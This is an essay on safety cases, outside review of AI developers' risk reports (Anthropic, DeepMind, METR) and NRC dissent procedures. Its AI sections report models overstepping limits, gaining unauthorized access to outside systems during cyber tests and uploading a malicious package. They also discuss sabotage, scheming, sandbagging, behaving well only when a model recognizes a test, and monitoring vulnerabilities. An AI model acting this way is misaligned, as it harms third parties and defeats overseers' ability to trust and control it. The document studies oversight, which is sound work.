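Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, where many people were recommending safety cases. After reading what she could find about them, she opposed using them to regulate American industry. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her argument, which she summarized in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

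Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a regulator asks engineers to argue that their system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer who reads a persuasive argument may do the same. She said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

Other researchers have found some support for this. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and concluded that the frequency of logical fallacies was significant. Three cases are too few to show how common bad reasoning is across industry, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is poor. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers consider it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible,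 to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson also doubts that regulators can assess these safety arguments, because a company can choose almost any form of argument or analysis and no assessor is an expert in all of them. She describes a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, and he had no answer.

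Finally, she points out that advocates of safety cases have not scientifically compared them with other kinds of regulation, and that civil aviation and the Navy's SUBSAFE program have excellent records without them. In her 2011 paper, she also said that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

Wilkinson reviewed Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He replied that she gave no source for this last claim and that published North Sea data did not support it. He had worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001 and helped develop the British system. He thought confirmation bias was precisely why Britain and Australia put so much weight on a rigorous challenge from the regulator, a subject her paper largely neglected. He also thought she relied too much on the Nimrod, whose safety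 case he called seriously flawed. He cited a 2003 literature review for HSE, which found good support for the idea that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations so rigorously.

Wilkinson is right about the missing source, but the North Sea data he cites can't settle the question either. They start in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations took effect, so they can't show what changed when the regulations came in. Leveson's comparison with aviation is also limited because, as she points out herself, industries and countries differ in so many ways that their accident rates reveal little about how best to regulate them. Wilkinson similarly argues that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules much more easily than a regulator facing dozens of companies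 and unique platforms.

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that rigorous evidence is scarce, and they more or less agree on what goes wrong when nobody competent challenges a safety argument. Leveson doubts that most governments will ever pay for enough competent people, but Wilkinson had worked for a government that did.

### A regulator that argues back

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who wanted organizations to give frontline staff clear rules, also strongly advocates safety cases. His *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012) lists five conditions for a working system. Companies must identify and control hazards systematically, involve their workers, and make their case to a regulator that can reject it. The regulator must be competent, independent and well funded, and the law must impose a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

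The general duty matters because it applies where no specific rule does. After the Texas City explosion, US regulators proposed $87 million in additional fines against BP, partly because relief valves at the refinery did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most American refineries had old valves that did not meet it. Hopkins argues that under a general duty, the question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable. But courts often look to good industry practice, so BP's point about other refineries might still have helped it.

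Hopkins thinks safety cases work well only with a capable regulator, and he blames the Nimrod failure on the lack of one. The Air Force approved the case at an internal "customer acceptance conference" and never submitted it to an outside regulator. QinetiQ's role as independent adviser did not make up for this.

Accepting the safety case is only the start of the regulator's job. Hopkins wants inspectors to take a control that the case relies on, such as the automatic fire pump, and check on site that it works as the company said it would. Inspectors need to understand how accidents happen and be able to talk to a company's risk managers as equals, so regulators would have to pay them much more than usual.

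Few countries have done this. According to Leveson's figures from 2014, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, all with at least a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. When the US introduced new safety management rules after Deepwater Horizon, the head of its offshore regulator said, "We will do very few audits ourselves," because he wanted companies to take responsibility.

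The legal scholar Rena Steinzor had already questioned whether the British approach would work in America. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she describes a US agency under pressure to adopt a system in which each installation needs a plan that typically runs to several hundred pages. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), she objects that the method relies on a regulatory culture to deliver its value. Hopkins similarly calls it a serious error to think that passing the law is enough. A country can copy Britain's regulations in a year, but training the inspectors and getting companies used to being challenged by them would take much longer. AI developers' safety arguments would face the same shortage of people qualified to challenge them.

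### Eight hundred pages

Even Britain's system may have drifted toward compliance. Emma Thompson and Mark Taylor, consultants at the environmental and safety firm ERM, support safety cases but think the cases have lost their original purpose. They write that safety cases were once used to challenge how a company designed and ran its platform, but that people in the industry now see them as a way to satisfy the regulator. Thompson and Taylor call the resulting "tick box" approach ill-advised at best and dangerous at worst.

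The British rules grew from 17 regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Thompson and Taylor say a safety case can run to 800 or 1,000 pages. HSE's specialists each want enough detail to assess their own subject, and the document has to be self-contained, so it may cover explosions as well as room temperatures and washbasins. Thompson and Taylor suggest moving such material elsewhere, linking to technical databases and writing a short version that offshore workers could use.

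They report a perception and do not count bad safety cases. But other evidence supports it. Managers complained about bureaucracy in the 1995 evaluation, and Burger heard in 2019 that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable. Cullen himself later wrote that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

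Power's account of blame helps explain the growth. An engineer may be blamed for leaving out a calculation, but not for adding ten pages. The extra length also makes it easier for the regulator to miss a weak inference.

### Arguing the other side

One remedy is to require a reviewer to look for defeaters by asking what would make each part of the argument wrong. On the imaginary platform, the reviewer might doubt some of the evidence, because the smoke calculation assumes that every door is shut. Or the reviewer might doubt the inference, because people could die even if both subclaims are true. Leaking gas might explode before it burns and bring down the wall of the living quarters.

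The reviewer writes each doubt beside the part of the argument it affects. The team then has to answer it with evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. Any doubt the team can't resolve stays in the document, so that whoever makes the final decision knows about it.

In a counter-case, a separate group writes the strongest argument it can that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, the top claim might have been that a fire could destroy the aircraft in flight. To support this, the group would have needed to identify a source of fuel, something hot enough to ignite it and a reason the crew could not put the fire out. The aircraft had all three. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Thirty years of safe flying would not have disproved any of these points.

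That is easy to write after the crash. A group working in 2004 would have had to search the whole aircraft without knowing where the fire would start. But it would at least have been looking for something that could cause a fire, whereas the team that wrote the real safety case was documenting an aircraft it believed to be safe.

The evidence for counter-cases is mostly indirect. Berg's risk managers, who had different incentives from the loan officers, cut mortgage defaults despite knowing less, but this may be harder to do in engineering. In a later message to the same mailing list, Leveson warned that review will not solve the problem when the methods for analyzing a system are inadequate. If nobody knows how to predict what a complex piece of software will do, it is as hard to argue that the software is dangerous as that it is safe. The burden of proof then decides whether the system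 runs while both sides are still guessing.

Counter-cases can also become paperwork. If a company requires every safety case to list ten defeaters, its engineers will soon learn to supply ten that they can easily answer. Someone outside the team has to choose the defeaters and be able to stop the project if the answers are poor.

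## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments found?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, now publish arguments about how much risk their models pose, and a handful of outsiders have reviewed those arguments. The reviewers have caught mistakes and missing evidence, but none of them can hold back a model. Berg's mortgage reviewers and the Navy's engineers did have that kind of power.

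### From three claims to eight

In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for a safety argument it had committed to write. Its safety framework, the policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, called for an "affirmative case" once its models passed a certain threshold, which none had yet reached. The case would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developer did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wanted to find the difficulties before the case was required, and they knew of no such document from any other frontier developer.

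The pilot assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The team examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the argument: the model was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The team concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

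Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were only estimating the level of risk, and "safety case" might imply that they had shown it to be below a level fixed in advance. A reviewer can therefore agree that the risk is low even if no one has specified an acceptable level.

By early 2026 Anthropic was using four general claims and eight pathways, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recorded in a review. The August 2026 version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment now has eight claims, which in plainer words are:

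1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning present across situations, and that Anthropic has missed.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed because it appears only in certain situations is low.
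5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from hidden misalignment that is pervasive.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats it needed to consider.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The argument depends most on the third claim, because Anthropic would expect its safeguards to be only "somewhat likely" to help if a model had hidden, pervasive misalignment. It supports the third claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Taken separately, none of these supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat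 unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

That is reasonable if each kind of evidence would be misleading for a different reason. But a model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could make both the earlier models' record and the new model's results look reassuring. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is not independent.

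### Six outsiders and a DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind has published an argument closer to a traditional safety case. DeepMind claims that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

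*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and their combined effort was roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. They then checked its scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and searched every step for defeaters, or reasons it might not hold. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

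Outside reviewers disputed DeepMind's premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one bad change without trying to hide anything, and the usual controls did not stop it.

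The CrowdStrike outage is a good counter-example, but Knight Capital is a weaker one than it looks. DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Another DeepMind paper described severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and DeepMind could argue that even the CrowdStrike outage falls short of that. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind should have defined. Both events were also accidents, so they show how much damage one change can do, but not how easily a model could plan such a change.

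The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests supported a narrower conclusion than the one it drew. The results were moderately good evidence that Gemini did poorly on the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked dangerous stealth abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Its paper did not make clear whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research group or by a company with about 185,000 employees.

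Barrett and colleagues could not tell from DeepMind's safety framework or its published document on Gemini 2.5 whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the field. But if no decision depended on the case, even an excellent version would not have made the deployment safer.

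One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent the method they used, so their praise for it deserves some caution. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review and commented on a draft near the end. They write that with closer contact, they might have sent the case back almost at once and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of the three months reconstructing it.

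### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments repeatedly and with much better access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It did so after reading the unredacted report, an internal review and other confidential material, and asking Anthropic's staff questions.

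One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find an error. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes are less informative if training has penalized the model for writing down bad intentions, because it may learn to leave them out. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

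METR used a checklist, which suggests that checklists and risk judgment are compatible. The checklist worked because METR knew which answers the safety argument depended on and kept asking questions after the first reply.

Anthropic made other changes too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues say that the two reviews and the drafting led them to revise their threat models substantially, and supported training changes meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. However, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, and had managed only one interview when it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for the models. Opus 4 was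 already in use, so the review could influence later models but not the decision to release this one.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026). METR reviewed two drafts and expected Anthropic to make the public report consistent with the later one (METR, 2026).

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The report's evidence included a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and they had all agreed, up to about 17 percent of its staff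 could have held the opposite view (at 95 percent confidence). METR updated its review to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but did not change its judgment. It was criticizing the argument, not saying that the risk was high.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the eight-claim misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence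 suggested.

An argument that a model is too weak to do much damage won't hold for long, because the company is working to make the next one stronger. Barrett and colleagues made this criticism of DeepMind, whose safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the company was trying to improve. They wanted the safety case to state what observation would invalidate it.

METR's next review concerned an estimate very close to a limit. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of the report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading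 indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. "Not yet" is accurate if the question is whether Anthropic's best estimate had crossed the threshold, but "about two" would have told readers more about the speedup.

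METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while doubting some of the reasons for them. In response, Anthropic has corrected its reports and changed some of its training. Cases where these reviews changed a release are harder to find.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

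Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

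Anthropic then widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would catch incidents that look different or that Claude would not recognize as incidents.

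Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to put its records in order for someone else. Britain's offshore regulator claimed the same indirect benefit for safety cases. This benefit is easy to overlook in a published review because the company may fix the problem before the reviewer starts work.

Outsiders can also push a company toward a more candid explanation. Anthropic had told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that position, according to criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way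 by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on August 4 that its own test had caused. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. This time AISI had left internet access on deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. That was its normal practice, which it has since stopped.

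Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September about an AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

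### Who decides what a reviewer can see and publish?

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could edit or block some of what METR wrote. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR (2026) says that it drafted a summary, that Anthropic could then edit the text, and that METR signed off on the result. For the October 20 review, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The harsh verdict that Anthropic allowed METR to publish supports their account. But a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a report may soften it, and outsiders can't see what the reviewer left out for that reason.

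By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, describes Anthropic giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its publications. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

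OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. The terms on employee conversations matter because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers a month earlier, and one of them reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

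OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, but thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors and points out that nobody forced it to pick any.

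Two of the assessors have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

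| Reviewer | What it could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, through remote access over ten business days; METR ran five tasks | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
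| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits, for six people over four months | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests, on site for six weeks | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

A developer's right to redact an outside review can matter almost as much as a right to veto it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second publication on November 5, METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair reason, since a public account of how to accelerate AI research could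 increase the danger, but readers must still trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

METR won the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Rights like these prevent a heavily edited report from passing as a complete one, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

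Financial dependence is less of a problem than with ordinary auditors, whose clients pay them. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and in August 2026 it announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything worth reviewing. A company that disliked a report could offer less access next time without breaking any financial rule.

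### The case for going inside, and the case against

Anthropic argues for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, because it cannot publish some of the evidence about its models without helping criminals or competitors. It argues that if outsiders can see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, the public gets a better answer than it could from the published documents alone. Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

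Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires embedding testers in the AI company. It wants to know whether training gives models a reason to subvert oversight, whether they do so when the company uses them internally, and whether anyone would notice. A customer who sends questions to a finished model can't see most of this. METR's experience supports the argument. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI.

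The writer SE Gyges argued against relying on METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September 2026. Anthropic later announced that METR's new team would work without a veto, which was only one reason for doubt. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have the legal power to demand documents and order changes, while METR works under an agreement that Anthropic chose to offer. Even with legal powers, examiners watched Silicon Valley Bank for a year without making it deal with its losses.

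Embedded staff may also adopt the company's view, as the risk team's head did at Credit Suisse, and it is unclear how long the same people should stay. Holding several companies' secrets in one small organization creates another risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a group with employee-like access to frontier developers is an obvious target.

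Working with several companies also helps a reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control. A reviewer who has seen four companies can notice that one lacks a safeguard the others have, much as the ECB's second line compares banks. A single company would also find it harder to restrict such a reviewer's access.

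Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, raises a different objection, that auditing is premature while the science is unsettled. A financial auditor can compare accounts with accounting standards, but researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model would turn against its developer. METR's November assessment gives her some support. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence formally and found the discussion valuable but the outputs not directly useful.

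But some of the reviewers' most useful work, such as checking whether Anthropic had put pressure on its models' working notes and whether it had searched all the relevant transcripts, did not depend on settled science. An outsider with enough access and persistence can check facts like these now. Whether a model is safe is a much harder question, and METR has given its best guess, with reasons, rather than a certification.

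## Do protected dissent procedures bring out concerns and change decisions?

Outside reviewers depend on what a company is willing to show them. The people who built a system may know where the evidence for its safety is weak, but telling a manager can damage their careers. Protected dissent procedures are meant to let them object on the record without that risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such a procedure since 1980, and evaluators have repeatedly asked its staff how well it works.

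### Disagreement and wrongdoing

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that a manager deleted a failed test from a safety report. If she reports it, she is accusing the manager of wrongdoing, and an investigator can find out whether it happened. Now suppose the report is complete, but she thinks the results are too weak to justify releasing the model. Her manager has read the same results and disagrees. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, so there is no misconduct to investigate. She needs somebody competent to consider her argument, preferably before the release.

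Whistleblower laws mostly deal with the first situation. An NRC study of reprisal, published with redactions in the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), defines whistleblowing as lawfully disclosing what an employee reasonably believes is evidence of a legal violation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category can cover a lawful decision, because the danger need not involve a broken rule. But an engineer who thinks nobody knows how large a risk is may struggle to show that it is substantial and specific.

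The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general or another investigator, and handles disagreements about technical, legal or policy questions through one of two dissent procedures. Employees use non-concurrence while a document is still a draft, and a differing professional opinion once the agency has taken a position.

### Objecting before the decision

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, the staff responsible for it sign to show they agree. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2020), someone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can file a non-concurrence instead of signing.

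The employee normally has to discuss the disagreement informally first. If that fails, she explains on a form her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and what she would do instead. Her supervisor reads it and may join the objection. She and a coordinator then agree on a summary of the issues. If she has asked for a written answer, the coordinator explains what the agency changed or why it changed nothing. The form then goes to everyone else who has to sign, and people who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.

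Except in rare circumstances, the agency can't issue the document until the executive above the person issuing it approves the answer to the non-concurrence. A non-concurrence can therefore delay a decision, but the agency can still go ahead over the objection.

An employee who wants to avoid this can ask to have her name taken off the document. Her supervisor must tell the others that she disagreed, but the official copy will not mention her.

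### Objecting afterwards

Any employee or contractor can use a differing professional opinion to challenge an established position, even if they did not work on it. The NRC (2023) directive describes the steps and sets deadlines, which applied until March 2026.

1. The employee describes the agency's position, why she disagrees, what could happen if the agency does not change course and what it should do instead. A manager can file on her behalf to keep her name confidential, but the program does not accept anonymous filings.
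2. A program manager has ten business days to check that the issue qualifies, and may try to settle it in a meeting.
3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the issue. If the employee has suggested members, the panel should include one of them. Panelists should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the position she is challenging. They have 75 business days to report.
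4. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, gives her a written decision with reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
5. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot appeal.
6. When the case is closed, managers consider releasing the file to the public if the employee has asked them to.

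The panel is fairly independent, but the head of the office whose position is in dispute makes the decision after reading the panel's report. An appeal partly corrects for this. If everyone met the deadlines, a filing and an appeal could together take nearly eleven months. The employee must carry out any work that follows from the final decision, even if she still thinks the decision is wrong.

### The earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

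Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline fault very close to the plant. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later reported that this fault and two others could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes it was designed for.

Peck argued that the company had to use the new figures to show that its safety equipment met the requirements for that design earthquake, or stop running the reactors. Other NRC staff thought an older study had settled the matter. That study had examined a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, but with less conservative methods. The two sides disagreed partly about which standard the plant's license required and partly about how much to trust the older study.

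Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012. When that did not change the NRC's position, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. A panel reviewed it. The responsible office rejected his main argument in 2014, and he appealed. That August the Associated Press obtained his confidential filing and reported on it. In September the executive director denied the appeal, and the NRC released the case file.

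Peck got a detailed written answer, and outsiders could eventually read both sides. But the process took about fourteen months, and the reactors could keep running during that time. His objection did not change the decision, but that doesn't show that the procedure failed. The panel may have been right, and no earthquake has tested either view.

### How often does dissent change a decision?

The NRC has much better records of how its staff feel about the procedures than of what the procedures achieve. Agency reviews in 1987, 1989–1990 and 1994 all found that employees feared reprisal. In 2000 the inspector general's auditors tried to count the formal opinions staff had filed and concluded that the agency had no accurate list.

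The NRC Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), describes an earlier version of the system, in which one panel handled an informal filing and another handled the case if the employee pursued it. The auditors interviewed 27 people who had filed. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 who offered an opinion did not consider the program effective. Even so, 18 said they would use it again.

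The auditors found objective evidence of delays and conflicts of interest. The first stage was supposed to take 49 days, but at the slowest office it averaged 198. One panelist had to check his own calculations. In another case, every member of the first panel reported to a director who disagreed with the employee, and the panel sided with the director. A second panel, whose members did not report to him, reversed the decision. The evidence was presumably much the same both times, so the second panel's independence may well explain the reversal, though this is only one case.

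The agency's executive director objected to judging the program by whether employees were satisfied. He argued that its purpose was disclosure, not consensus, and that a good process could reject someone's view. His argument is reasonable, but it makes it more important to know whether decisions ever change.

For NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel of managers and a union representative reviewed every case filed since 1994. Its tasks included identifying employees who had not been properly recognized for objections that benefited public safety. The NRC revised the procedure in 2004.

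By 2014, employees had filed 28 opinions under the revised procedure and the agency had decided 24 of them, according to NRC (2014). The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. These results were much better than those in 2000, but the survey did not include filers who had left the agency, perhaps because of how it treated them.

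The next large review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), compiled more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, surveys and earlier evaluations. Employees who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly worried about how much time it took. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but contained nothing specific to the other concerns. In May 2019 the NRC ordered work on Harrison's recommendations, which included smaller panels for simple issues and someone like an ombudsman to help resolve conflicts.

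Harrison also found wide agreement that the number of filings is a poor measure of success. The number may fall because managers have started to listen earlier or because employees have given up. Many interviewees thought the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal way to be heard.

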